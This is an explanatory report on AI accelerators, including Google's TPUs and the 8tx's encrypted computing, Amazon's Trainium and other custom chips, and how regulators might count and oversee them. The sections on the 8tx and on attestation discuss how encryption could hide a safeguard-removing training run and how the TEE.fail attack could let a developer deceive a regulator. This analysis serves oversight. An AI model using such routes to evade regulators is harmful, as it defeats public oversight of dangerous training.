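*Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) traces the TPU to Google's own needs, such as voice recognition and translation. Google began using the first version in 2015. It could only run trained models (inference), and it calculated in 8-bit integers. The second version, in 2017, added training, high-bandwidth memory and direct links between chips. Google began renting TPUs to cloud customers in 2018.

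| Chip | Year | Peak PFLOP/s per chip | Memory | Chips per pod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v1 | 2015 | 0.09 (8-bit integers) | 8 GB | No pods |
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 0.05 (16-bit) | 16 GB | 256 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 0.12 (16-bit) | 32 GB | 1,024 |
| TPU v4 | 2020 | 0.28 (16-bit) | 32 GB | 4,096 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 0.46 (16-bit) | 95 GB | 8,960 |
| Trillium (v6e) | 2024 | 0.92 (16-bit) | 32 GB | 256 |
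| Ironwood | 2025 | 2.3 (16-bit), 4.6 (8-bit) | 192 GB | 9,216 |
| TPU 8t | 2026 | 12.6 (4-bit) | 216 GB | 9,600 |
| TPU 8i | 2026 | 10.1 (4-bit) | 288 GB | 1,152 |

A pod is a group of chips that communicate over the TPU's own fast links. Customers usually rent part of a pod, called a slice.

In April 2026, Google split a TPU generation into separate training and inference chips for the first time. The TPU 8t is for training, and the TPU 8i is for running models and for reinforcement learning. The 8i has faster memory (8.6 terabytes per second against the 8t's 6.5) and three times as much storage on the processor itself. Both chips can run various workloads, though, according to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*.

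Google's claim that the 8t has "nearly 3x" the computing performance per pod compares the 8t's 4-bit speed with Ironwood's 8-bit speed. A pod of 9,600 8t chips has a 4-bit peak of 121 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is 1,000 PFLOP/s), which is 2.8 times the 8-bit peak of 42.5 that Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* gives for Ironwood, which has no faster 4-bit mode. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) says that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of the 8t's matrix unit, so the 8t's 8-bit peak should be about 6.3 PFLOP/s per chip. In 8-bit training, a pod would then be only about 40% faster than an Ironwood pod. The 8t's memory is a little slower than Ironwood's, which reads about 7.4 terabytes per second. TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* says the 8t has twice the memory bandwidth, but Google doubled the bandwidth of the links between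 chips, not that of the memory.

Google announced two more systems on 9 November 2026. The 8i Max combines two 8i chips and is meant for models with a very long context window, which is the amount of text or other data a model can consider at once. The 8tx combines the 8t chip with the 8i's network and an AMD processor, and it encrypts data while a model is working on it. Both are new configurations of existing chips, according to the hardware site ServeTheHome, cited in TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*.

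Both should launch in 2027, according to *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips* (Kitson, 2026). Google Cloud's product page, updated after the November announcement, still marked all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon". Google used to release a new TPU about every two years, and *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Vahdat expects the pace to increase further. Forecasters should therefore keep separate dates for a TPU's announcement, its use inside Google and its availability to customers.

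### The systolic array

The main part of a TPU is a grid of simple arithmetic units called a systolic array. In the first TPU, the grid had 256 rows and 256 columns. Before a multiplication starts, the chip loads one weight into each of the 65,536 units. The inputs then enter at the left edge, one per row. On each clock cycle, each unit multiplies the input passing through it by its weight and adds the product to a running sum from the unit above. The input then moves right and the sum moves down, and finished results come out at the bottom.

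This design lets the chip read each input once and use it 256 times. When the grid is full, it does 65,536 multiplications per tick while taking in only 256 new numbers. Moving numbers around a chip often uses more energy and space than the arithmetic itself, so moving fewer of them lets a TPU devote more of its silicon to multiplying. Nvidia's GPUs have had matrix units since 2017, but these are smaller, and the circuits around them can handle a much wider range of programs.

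A large grid is wasteful when the work doesn't fill it. A matrix of 128 by 128 numbers occupies only a quarter of the cells in a 256-by-256 grid. The grid must also load new weights for each block of a large matrix, which takes too long if only one input passes through before the next change. Training avoids both problems because its matrices have thousands of rows and the chip processes a large batch of text with the same weights, but generating text one piece at a time fills the grid poorly.

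### Optical links between thousands of chips

In training, the chips often combine their corrections to the model's weights by passing them around a ring. Each chip adds its own numbers to those from one neighbour and sends the result to the next, so fast links between neighbours are enough. Google arranges the 8t chips in a 3D torus, a three-dimensional grid in which every chip links to six neighbours and every row loops back to its start.

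Google builds large pods from blocks of 64 chips, with copper cables inside each block. Data travels between blocks as light through optical circuit switches, in which tiny mirrors steer each beam from one fibre to another. An ordinary network switch adds more delay and uses more power because it converts the light into electrical signals, reads the address on each packet and converts the signals back into light. The mirrors take much longer to change a route, but a training run can keep the same routes for days or weeks. Operators can turn the mirrors to swap out a block with a faulty chip or divide a pod into slices of different shapes.

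The Decoder's *Google unveils 8th gen TPUs agent platform and Workspace AI layer* contrasts the 9,600 TPUs in a pod with the 576 accelerators that Nvidia can connect by NVLink. This comparison somewhat overstates Google's advantage, because a Rubin GPU is 2.8 times as fast as an 8t at both 8-bit and 4-bit precision. A TPU pod has about 17 times as many chips as one of Nvidia's 576-GPU systems, but only about six times the peak speed.

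A weakness of the torus is that data for a distant chip has to pass through many others, up to half of each ring. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that the longest route in a torus of 1,024 chips takes 16 steps. If 9,600 chips formed a grid of 20 by 20 by 24, it would take 32. This hardly matters when chips exchange data mostly with their neighbours, but mixture-of-experts models send pieces of text to chips all over the system. Google therefore replaced the torus in the 8i with a network called Boardfly, which has more direct optical links between groups of chips and needs at most seven steps.

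Google's Virgo network, which connects pods to one another, can link 134,000 of the 8t chips. Gupta and Mugazambi write that Google's software can spread one training job over more than a million. At 8-bit precision and 30% utilisation, a million 8t chips would finish the 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier examples in about 15 hours. Google hasn't said that anyone has done a run of that size.

### What an operation costs on a TPU

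Nvidia's accounts show a gross margin of roughly 75%, so a $37,000 B200 probably costs the company a little over $9,000 to make. Google avoids that margin on a TPU by paying TSMC, the memory suppliers and a design partner that turns Google's architecture into a finished product. Broadcom was the only design partner from 2015 until MediaTek joined for the eighth generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*.

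Ironwood and Nvidia's B200 are easy to compare because they were on sale at the same time and have nearly the same arithmetic speed and memory size. Google has never published what it pays for a TPU, so the table uses an estimate of about $15,000 per Ironwood chip. This assumes that the chip costs as much to make as a B200 and that the design partner keeps 40% of the price. The table also assumes the same power use for both chips, a four-year life with no idle time, and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour for electricity and the building together. It leaves out interest, staff and repairs.

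| | B200 | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit PFLOP/s | 2.25 | 2.3 |
| Accelerator | $37,000 (Epoch AI estimate) | $15,000 (assumed) |
| Share of server and network | $12,000 (assumed) | $12,000 (assumed) |
| Power including cooling | 1.5 kW (assumed) | 1.5 kW (assumed) |
| Hardware cost per hour | $1.40 | $0.77 |
| Power and building per hour | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Total per chip-hour | $1.70 | $1.07 |
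| Cost of 10^18 FLOP at 40% utilisation | $0.52 | $0.32 |
| Cost of a 10^26 FLOP run | $52 million | $32 million |

Under these assumptions the TPU chip is 59% cheaper, but the training run is only 38% cheaper, since servers, buildings and electricity cost the same either way. If Google pays $25,000 per chip, the saving shrinks to 22%. The two runs would cost the same if engineers reached only 25% utilisation on the TPU and 40% on the B200.

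Google reported 46% utilisation for PaLM, a language model it trained on 6,144 TPU v4 chips in 2022, which is some evidence that TPUs can reach 40% utilisation. Google's own researchers knew the chip well, though, and an outside team might do worse at first.

These figures are costs for an owner who keeps the chips busy, so they are far below what renting would cost. At the late November 2026 rental price of $9.52 an hour for a B200, the same run would cost about $294 million. In a market that tight, owning chips saves much more than choosing a TPU over a GPU. The tight market also lets Google sell TPUs well above cost and still undercut Nvidia.

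Among the newest chips, Google's 8t has 36% of the peak speed of Nvidia's Rubin GPU at 8 and 4 bits. At equal utilisation, the 8t is therefore the better buy only if it costs less than 36% as much as a Rubin GPU, including the server, network, space and power for each. That is quite possible, but neither Google nor Nvidia has published the prices needed to check.

Gupta and Mugazambi of Google say the 8t delivers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's training performance per dollar. The 8t's peak speed at 4-bit precision is also 2.7 times Ironwood's at 8-bit. Google doesn't explain its calculation, but the match suggests that it compares 4-bit training on the 8t with 8-bit training on Ironwood and assumes the chips cost about the same. If so, a developer who trains in 8 bits would get only about 1.4 times as much performance per dollar from the 8t as from Ironwood.

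### Design costs, software and the risk of a wrong guess

A company that designs its own chip pays the same design cost however many it makes. Suppose a new TPU costs $1 billion for engineers, test chips and software. That adds $500 per chip if Google makes two million, but $50,000 if it makes 20,000, which is more than the $22,000 saving per chip in the table. At that saving, Google would need about 45,000 chips to recover the $1 billion. Google can easily use that many, but most AI companies can't. Splitting a generation into two chips also means paying for two designs.

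Software has been a bigger obstacle for outsiders. Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a programming framework that developed around Nvidia's GPUs, while Google's own teams mostly use JAX. On a TPU, a program called a compiler has to plan in advance how data will move through the arrays and links. In April 2026 Google released a preview of direct PyTorch support, which runs existing models without a rewrite. Getting a model to run is still much easier than getting it to run fast, which is presumably why OpenAI advertised for an engineer to lead the optimisation of its models on TPUs when it decided to buy them.

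The third risk is that models may change after a chip is designed. Planning for a chip released in 2026 began around 2023, when few people expected models to spend so much computation on long chains of reasoning. To adapt the 8i to this change, Google added the new network and replaced the four circuits in each Ironwood chip that look up scattered data with one that combines results from different cores, a step needed constantly when generating long answers. If the next kind of model doesn't rely on large matrix multiplications, TPU owners will have more trouble than GPU owners. Google reduces this risk by designing chips with the Google DeepMind researchers who will use them, but companies that buy TPUs have no such influence.

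### Anthropic, OpenAI and Oracle

Google trains and runs its Gemini models on TPUs. Apple also used TPUs to train the language models it introduced in 2024, with 8,192 TPU v4 chips for the larger one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has trained on TPUs as well as chips from Nvidia and Amazon. TPUs are therefore the clearest evidence that a company can train leading models without Nvidia's chips.

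Vahdat counted nearly 100 TPU customers in November 2026, including AI labs, trading firms and universities. Some now put the chips in their own data centres. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes three announcements in late October that show the scale.

Anthropic has made the largest commitments to TPUs. In the filing for its stock market listing, the company disclosed $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom and $114.5 billion of commitments to Google Cloud. It also estimated that it could spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU computing between 2028 and 2031. Parekh adds these up to roughly $400 billion, about half of all Anthropic's computing commitments. But only the $161.2 billion is both committed and definitely for TPUs. Anthropic doesn't say in the filing how much of the Google Cloud money will go to TPUs, and the $125 billion to $150 billion is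 an estimate, although Kitson describes it as an agreement to purchase.

The Information reported that OpenAI intends to buy TPUs, but not how many or for how much. OpenAI rented some through Google Cloud in 2025 and then said it had no current plans to use them, so the new plan could change too. OpenAI also plans to keep buying from Nvidia. Huang wrote in August 2026 that it had committed to spending about $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030.

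Oracle will offer the 8t and 8i on its cloud from 2027, becoming the first large rival of Google Cloud to do so. It is buying the chips, and large customers that it shares with Google will use them.

Google can't fill all this demand yet. Kitson reports that customers have reserved the entire existing stock, and Google is looking for more suppliers. TSMC and the memory makers also serve Nvidia and the other designers of custom chips, so an order for TPUs may take capacity from another accelerator.

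TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* reports that the financial firm Fubon projects Google will deploy 12 to 15 million ninth-generation TPUs by 2028, compared with 12.4 million data-centre GPUs from Nvidia. Google has not confirmed this, and TechSpot labels the story a rumour. The projection would be hard to meet. Fubon itself doubts that TSMC could make that many chips and expects Intel to be involved. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networks, the chips would need 24 to 30 gigawatts, as much as 240 to 300 data centres of 100 megawatts each.

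Even if the projection is right, equal numbers of chips wouldn't mean equal computing power. Fifteen million chips as fast as the 8t would match only 5.4 million Rubin GPUs. The ninth generation should be faster because each package will have four processor dies, but Nvidia's chips will have improved by then too.

### What outsiders can learn from a sale

Google can install TPUs in its own data centres without a sales record or an outside buyer. It ran the first TPU for more than a year before disclosing it, and it was using TPU v4 in 2020, a year before the public launch. Nvidia could hardly keep a new chip secret in this way, because its customers and their suppliers would know about it and its quarterly accounts would show the revenue.

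Outsiders have to estimate how many chips Google has from Broadcom's revenue, orders for TSMC's wafers and packaging, memory shipments, and the power supply of Google's buildings. They can get a reasonable total this way, but they can learn little about which chips train models and which answer search queries. Google is one of the world's largest holders of AI computing power, so a count based on chip sales alone would miss a large part of the world total. The simplest remedy is to require companies to report the accelerators they install for themselves as well as those they sell.

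Sales and rentals produce records that a regulator could request. A seller knows the buyer, delivery address and price, and a cloud company knows who rents its chips, how many and for how long, because it has to bill for them. Anthropic's filing disclosed a great deal about its use of TPUs. Outsiders could not have learned this kind of information when Google was the only user.

Records of TPU sales and leases are often in dollars rather than chips. At $30,000 per installed chip, Anthropic's leases through Broadcom would cover about 5.4 million TPUs, but at $60,000 they would cover about 2.7 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said TPU sales contributed meaningfully to the growth of its cloud business in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no figure. The same chip could also be counted more than once, because Google may list it as sold, Oracle as installed and an AI developer as rented.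 A register would therefore have to follow individual chips.

Selling TPUs also weakens Google's ability to cut off users who break the rules. When every TPU was in a Google data centre, Google could cut off any user. It can't easily do that to a customer who owns the hardware, and a government that wanted a user cut off would have to go to Oracle or whichever company runs the data centre.

### What the TPU 8tx encrypts

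Cloud companies normally encrypt data when they store it or send it over a network. Dotson (2026) explains in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* that a processor has to decrypt the data to work on it. At that point, an administrator or an intruder with enough access could read it from memory. Confidential computing closes this gap by having the processor set up a protected area, or enclave, and encrypt its memory with a key that the machine's operator can't read.

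The 8tx extends this protection from the AMD host processor to the TPUs. Before a TPU gets direct access to the protected memory, the system checks its identity and security settings. User prompts, model weights and intermediate results stay encrypted in the host's memory and on the way to the TPU, according to AMD's description in TechRadar. While the TPU calculates, the hardware isolates the data from other programs. Google claims almost no loss of speed.

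*AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports AMD's claim that the 8tx is the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. The claim applies only to TPUs; Nvidia's GPUs have offered confidential computing for years, including on Google's cloud. Google had also built a related service with older TPUs. *Google launches Private AI Compute* (The Hacker News, 2025) describes how that service allowed only approved software to run on its servers and cut off administrators' access. The 8tx lets customers protect their own models and data.

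Google is aiming the 8tx at governments and regulated companies, and selected customers will be able to install it in their own data centres. But its protection may matter most to AI developers who use other companies' data centres, because they could place the weights of an expensive model there with less risk that the staff copy them.

The same encryption also hides the workload from regulators. The operator of an 8tx couldn't inspect the memory to find out whether a customer was running a chatbot or training a model on dangerous biological data. The operator would still know who the customer was, how many chips they used and for how long, and the chip count and time limit how large a training run could be. If an 8tx pod has 1,152 chips, like an 8i pod, it can do 3.8 × 10^25 4-bit operations in 30 days at full utilisation. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take one pod at least 80 days, or require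 several pods. It would therefore be difficult to hide a very large training run on the 8tx, but much easier to hide a smaller one, such as further training that removes a model's safeguards.

### Proving facts about a hidden workload

Confidential computing could also help a developer prove something about a model without revealing the model, using a method called attestation. When a program starts in an enclave, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the code and signs it with a secret key. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) explains that the signature is very difficult to forge because the manufacturer burned the key into the chip. Anyone can check that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the expected program.

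Suppose a safety institute has tested a model and recorded the fingerprint of its weights. The developer could run the model with a program that checks the weights against that fingerprint before loading them. An attestation of that program would assure the institute that users were getting the model it had tested, even though it never received a copy. Similarly, a training program could count its own operations and report the total to a regulator in a signed message.

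No government uses attestation this way yet, and it has limits. The fingerprint identifies a program, but somebody has to read the code to know what the program does. A report from one set of chips also can't rule out further training on other chips. For that, a regulator would need a complete list of the developer's chips, so it would still have to solve the problem of counting them.

The hardware's security could also fail. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from protected programs on AMD and Intel processors. An attacker needs physical access to the machine, which is hard to get in a Google data centre. But a developer who wanted to deceive a regulator might well own the data centre and so have that access. Google has not yet published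 key details of the 8tx's security, so outsiders can't judge how well it would resist such an attack.

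## Chips designed by Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Several of Google's rivals also design accelerators, mostly to avoid paying Nvidia's margin. Amazon has gone furthest, and its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has installed more than a million of its own Trainium chips. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI started later or have built less. Each new designer gives regulators another company to deal with, which seems to weaken the argument that AI chips are easy to govern because few companies supply them.

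### Trainium2 and Project Rainier

Amazon's chip subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, designs Trainium. AWS made the second version, Trainium2, available to customers in December 2024 and used it to build Project Rainier, a cluster for Anthropic. When the main campus opened in Indiana in October 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it had cost $11 billion and that its seven buildings held nearly 500,000 chips.

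Amazon links the chips in groups of 64, called UltraServers, using a fast connection called NeuronLink. A slower network connects the UltraServers within and between buildings. Amazon says Rainier has tens of thousands of UltraServers, but half a million chips would fill only about 7,800.

Reports also disagree about whether Rainier has half a million chips or a million. SiliconANGLE expected the campus to pass a million by the end of 2025. Amazon's announcement said Anthropic's Claude models would run on more than a million Trainium2 chips by then. That figure covered training and inference, and included chips outside Rainier. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Amazon still gave "500,000+" for Rainier, out of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips delivered in total.

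A Trainium2 has about two thirds of the peak speed of an H100, so Rainier is equivalent to roughly 330,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, it could finish the 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier examples in about nine days. Amazon says the cluster has more than five times the computing power that Anthropic used to train its previous models.

Amazon announced in 2026 that Anthropic had agreed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years in return for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. The full 5 gigawatts would exceed the 3.9 gigawatts AWS added for all its customers in 2025. Anthropic's engineers talk to Annapurna's almost daily and help decide what future Trainium chips will look like, so Anthropic has an influence over the chips it uses that buyers of Google's TPUs lack.

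### Many modest chips

Amazon has not tried to match Nvidia's performance per chip. The table compares Trainium with Nvidia's B300 and Rubin, using dense speeds. The Trainium3 memory and 8-bit figures come from AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025). The Trainium4 figures are Trainium3's multiplied by the ratios Amazon has announced.

| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Trainium4 (planned) | B300 | Rubin |
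|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First available | 2024 | 2025 | Second half of 2027 | 2025 | 2026 |
| 16-bit PFLOP/s | 0.67 | 0.67 | Not published | 2.25 | 4 |
| 8-bit PFLOP/s | 1.3 | 2.52 | Not published | 4.5 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit PFLOP/s | No 4-bit format | 2.52 | About 25 | 13.5 | 35 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB | 270 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.9 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s | About 24.5 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
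| 8-bit operations per byte read | 450 | 510 | Not published | 560 | 910 |
| Chips in one fast-linked system | 64 | 144 | Up to 1,152 | 72 | 72 |

A Trainium3 has little more than half the 8-bit speed of a B300. But as Tom's Hardware pointed out, Amazon puts 144 of them in an UltraServer, which matches a rack of 72 B300s. Smaller chips are cheaper to make and easier to cool, and a fault in one disables less of the system. Developers have to divide a model among more chips, though, and the chips then spend more time exchanging data. The trillion-weight model that needs 16 terabytes of memory for training would take up three Trainium2 UltraServers, but it fits in one Trainium3 UltraServer, which has 20.7 terabytes.

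Trainium chips also have a lot of memory bandwidth relative to their computing speed. A Trainium3 has to do about 510 8-bit operations per byte read from memory to stay fully busy, against 910 for Rubin, so less of its computing capacity sits idle when a model is generating text, which also helps with reinforcement learning. Its ratio differs from the B300's by only about a tenth.

For 16-bit training, Trainium3 is no faster than Trainium2. Amazon (2025) advertised 4.4 times the computing performance per UltraServer, an increase that comes from using 2.25 times as many chips, each nearly twice as fast at 8 bits. Amazon also claimed four times the energy efficiency. If that meant peak speed per watt, a Trainium3 would draw only half as much power as a Trainium2, which is hard to believe for a chip with nearly twice the 8-bit speed and 50% more memory. Amazon was probably measuring something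 else, such as the text a model generates per watt.

Even this much bandwidth isn't enough for the fastest text generation. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon's own model Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token. At one byte per weight, a single Trainium3 could read those 55 billion weights at most 89 times a second. In December 2026 AWS introduced Trainium3SR, which pairs Trainium3 with a second chip that keeps data in SRAM, a fast memory on the processor itself. Trainium3 reads the prompt and the second chip generates the text. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) gives a peak of 2,200 tokens a second for Ergo on the combined system, compared with 400 on Trainium3 alone. Trainium3SR is in limited preview.

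### How much Trainium saves

Nearly all the figures for savings come from Amazon. In October 2025, the company said Trainium2's price-performance was 30% to 40% better than that of competing options, according to PPC Land. Chief executive Andy Jassy was slightly more cautious in his 2026 letter to shareholders. According to Amazon's summary of the letter, Trainium2's price-performance is "about 30%" better than that of comparable, unnamed GPUs, and Trainium3's is another 30% to 40% better than Trainium2's.

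A 30% gain in price-performance lowers the cost of a given amount of work by 23%. If the gain applied fully to training, the $139 million example run would cost $107 million on Trainium2 and $76 to $82 million on Trainium3. Amazon has also said that customers including Anthropic cut their training and inference costs by "up to 50%", which is the best case among an unknown number of customers.

Jassy expects Trainium to save Amazon itself tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending once it is deployed at scale. On the October 2026 earnings call, Amazon said its chips had saved customers more than $2 billion in the quarter, according to 鲍 in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. This total includes savings from Graviton, Amazon's ordinary processor, so it is a poor measure of savings from AI chips.

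Xie and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, an outside firm, found that Trainium3 delivers more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300, the rack version of the B300, on the firm's benchmark for running models. The result doesn't cover training, and the GB300 is no longer Nvidia's newest system. AWS began renting out Nvidia's Rubin systems on 1 December 2026. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) quotes AWS chief executive Matt Garman as saying that the Rubin systems run models two and a half times as fast as the GB300 and train them nearly twice as fast. The training figure is well below the 3.5-fold gain that Nvidia advertises for Rubin over Blackwell.

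Amazon still buys heavily from Nvidia, and Garman plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over two years. Jassy said on the October call that AWS installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year. If about a million of those are Nvidia GPUs, more than half of AWS's new accelerators are probably Trainium chips, each much slower than a current Nvidia GPU.

### Trainium4

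Amazon announced Trainium4 in December 2025 with a target of at least six times Trainium3's 4-bit speed and four times its memory bandwidth. A year later, AWS CEO Matt Garman raised those targets to ten and five times, with twice Trainium3's memory. He expects the first Trainium4 UltraServers to be in production in the second half of 2027. That fits the letter in which Amazon CEO Andy Jassy put broad availability about 18 months away.

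Designers can rarely raise a chip's peak speed by two-thirds so close to its release, and Rubin's barely changed. AWS used AI agents to run hundreds of power-saving experiments on the design, and 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) reports that they made one important training circuit 30% more efficient. That can't account for the whole chip's increase in speed. Either Amazon's first target was deliberately low or the design changed substantially. A forecaster who used the first target would have underestimated the chip's speed by 40%.

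A factor of about two in the tenfold gain may come from the number format. Trainium3 processes 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones, and Amazon originally planned for Trainium4 to be six times faster at 4 bits but only three times faster at 8. If the same proportion holds now, 8-bit training would speed up fivefold. Large training runs may gain less than that because the links between chips only double in speed.

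Amazon has also changed how the chip stores 4-bit numbers, using trellis coding. Each number's value depends on the neighbouring numbers' bits as well as its own, so a series of numbers can match the original weights more closely without using more memory. Diamant (2026), in *AWS Trainium4 delivers the full value of 4-bit AI*, says this reaches 98% of the theoretical limit on precision. That figure compares the code with the best possible 4-bit code and doesn't measure how much accuracy a model keeps. He claims the format makes text generation cheaper and faster, which leaves open whether developers can train large models in it.

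Trainium4 will be much faster than Trainium3, with about 72% of Rubin's 4-bit speed. Garman says it is twice as power-efficient as Trainium3. If he means 4-bit operations per watt, each chip must draw five times as much power as a Trainium3 chip. A full system of 1,152 chips would peak at about 29,000 PFLOP/s in 4-bit operations, compared with 20,000 for Nvidia's planned system of 576 Rubin GPUs.

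### Maia, MTIA and OpenAI's chip

Microsoft announced its first accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023. It planned to release a second chip, for running models, in 2025, but The Information reported in June 2025 that design changes and staff departures had delayed mass production by at least six months. Microsoft introduced that chip, Maia 200, in January 2026 and said it was already in use at a data centre in Iowa. According to the company, Maia 200 delivers more than 5 PFLOP/s at 8-bit precision, has 216 gigabytes of memory and offers 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware Microsoft already had. Microsoft started much later than Google and Amazon, but Maia 200 is gaining more customers than its predecessor, according to Martin.

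Meta's MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator) began as a chip for running recommendation models, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. These models need a lot of memory but relatively little arithmetic, so a small chip is enough. Meta cancelled an early inference chip in 2022 after a disappointing trial and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead. A later version was running in its data centres by April 2024. Reuters reported in March 2025 that Meta was testing its first training chip and hoped to use its own chips for training by 2026. In March 2026 Meta said that MTIA 300 was in production for training recommendation models, and that later versions, due through 2027, would mainly run generative AI. Meta therefore met its 2026 goal, but for recommendation models rather than the large language models that most compute rules are about.

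OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025 that they would build 10 gigawatts of accelerators designed by OpenAI, enough to fill a hundred 100-megawatt data centres. They planned to install the first racks in the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029. Earlier reports described the first version of the chip as mainly for inference. A few racks would meet the starting date, so the gigawatts installed each year will be a better measure of whether the project is on schedule.

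Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all still depend on Nvidia or AMD. A company's first custom chip is therefore weak evidence that it can do without merchant chips, especially for training.

### One chip's path through the factories

Amazon doesn't own a chip factory. Its chip design subsidiary, Annapurna, decides what Trainium3 should do, and engineers then turn this design into a physical layout. Amazon has used outside partners for much of the layout work. Trade reports name Marvell for Trainium2 and the Taiwanese company Alchip for Trainium3. Google gives its partner, Broadcom, a larger role. As Epoch AI explains, Broadcom also orders the TPUs from TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google. OpenAI and Meta also work with Broadcom.

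TSMC reportedly makes Trainium3's processor dies with its 3-nanometre process, from the same family it uses for Rubin and Maia 200. Each Trainium3 has two dies and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The memory comes from one or more of the three large suppliers outside China: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. At the $10 to $20 per gigabyte that Epoch AI uses, the 144 gigabytes in a Trainium3 cost $1,400 to $2,900.

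In advanced packaging, the manufacturer mounts the dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of fine wiring. TSMC does most of this work too, under the name CoWoS. Because packaging lines are expensive and slow to build, they have often limited how many accelerators the world could produce, even when there were enough wafers.

Many designers therefore compete for the same capacity. Morgan Stanley forecast in mid-2025 that Nvidia would take about 60% of CoWoS-type packaging in 2026, Broadcom 15% and AMD 11%. Amazon's plan to sell Trainium3 to outside data centres at the end of 2027 also depends on this capacity, and the headline of Chen's *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (2026) links the decision to TSMC's capacity. Jassy had already written in his shareholder letter that Amazon might sell racks of its chips to other companies, and he mentioned Trainium specifically on the second-quarter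 earnings call (Chen, 2026, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*).

### Whether more designers make oversight harder

Outside China, which is building a separate supply chain, a new accelerator designer almost always becomes another customer of the same four manufacturers: TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Early in 2026 Epoch AI estimated that chips designed by Nvidia supplied just over 60% of the world's AI computing power, with most of the rest from Google and Amazon. In contract chip manufacturing, the research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of revenue at 71% in the third quarter of 2025 and Samsung's at 7%. TSMC's lead is larger still for the most advanced chips. In high-bandwidth memory, the research firm Counterpoint put SK Hynix's market share at 57% in the same quarter, Samsung's at 22% and Micron's at 21%.

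Governments could use this concentration to check what designers report. Each Trainium3 chip uses four stacks of memory, so if the memory makers delivered 4 million stacks for it, Amazon can't have more than a million finished chips. Wafer records allow a rougher check. A wafer holds about 60 dies if each die is close to the largest size that factories can print. If 70% of them work, a wafer yields 21 chips with two dies each, and a million chips take about 48,000 wafers. A designer that wanted to hide a large production run would need false records at several companies in different countries. These checks also cover chips that a company makes for its own data centres and never sells.

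The United States has already put some of the duty on manufacturers. Under a rule from January 2025, a manufacturer had to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer had ordered it or a trusted packaging company had confirmed that it had too few transistors to be one. The rule followed the discovery that a die TSMC had made for the Chinese designer Sophgo was in a Huawei accelerator. TSMC knew how many dies it had made for Sophgo and who had paid for them, but not who would use them.

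Manufacturers can't help much with governing chips after delivery, and the growing number of designers makes that harder. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI would each need their own circuits or firmware for a control built into the chip, such as a location check. Inspectors would have to test each version, and people who wanted to avoid the rule would look for the weakest one. Regulators also need to understand each new chip's specifications. Trainium3 and the B300 differ in performance by less than a factor of two at 8 bits but by more than a factor of five at 4 bits, so a limit may treat them as similar in one format and very different in the other.

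Custom chips have one advantage for regulators, which is that they are harder to smuggle as long as their designers keep them. Getting a Trainium out of an Amazon data centre is much harder than reselling an Nvidia server through a chain of dealers. That advantage shrinks once Amazon sells Trainium to others, as Google already does with TPUs.

### Intel and Samsung as alternatives

TSMC's customers have good reason to want a second manufacturer, because TSMC is short of capacity and most of its advanced factories are in Taiwan. Microsoft said in February 2024 that Intel would make one of Microsoft's chips with the 18A process, but didn't say which one. Later that year, Amazon signed up to use the same process for a networking chip rather than Trainium. In July 2025, Samsung won a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's AI6 chip, which is meant for cars and robots as well as data centres. The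 largest potential shift is at Google, where Fubon's projection for ninth-generation TPUs relies partly on Intel.

Chip designers may move packaging from TSMC to Intel before they move wafer production. Intel's packaging method, EMIB, can join TSMC-made dies to memory, so a designer can use it without redoing the chip's layout for another company's manufacturing process. TSMC would still know how many dies it had made, but a regulator would need Intel's records to learn how many became working accelerators.

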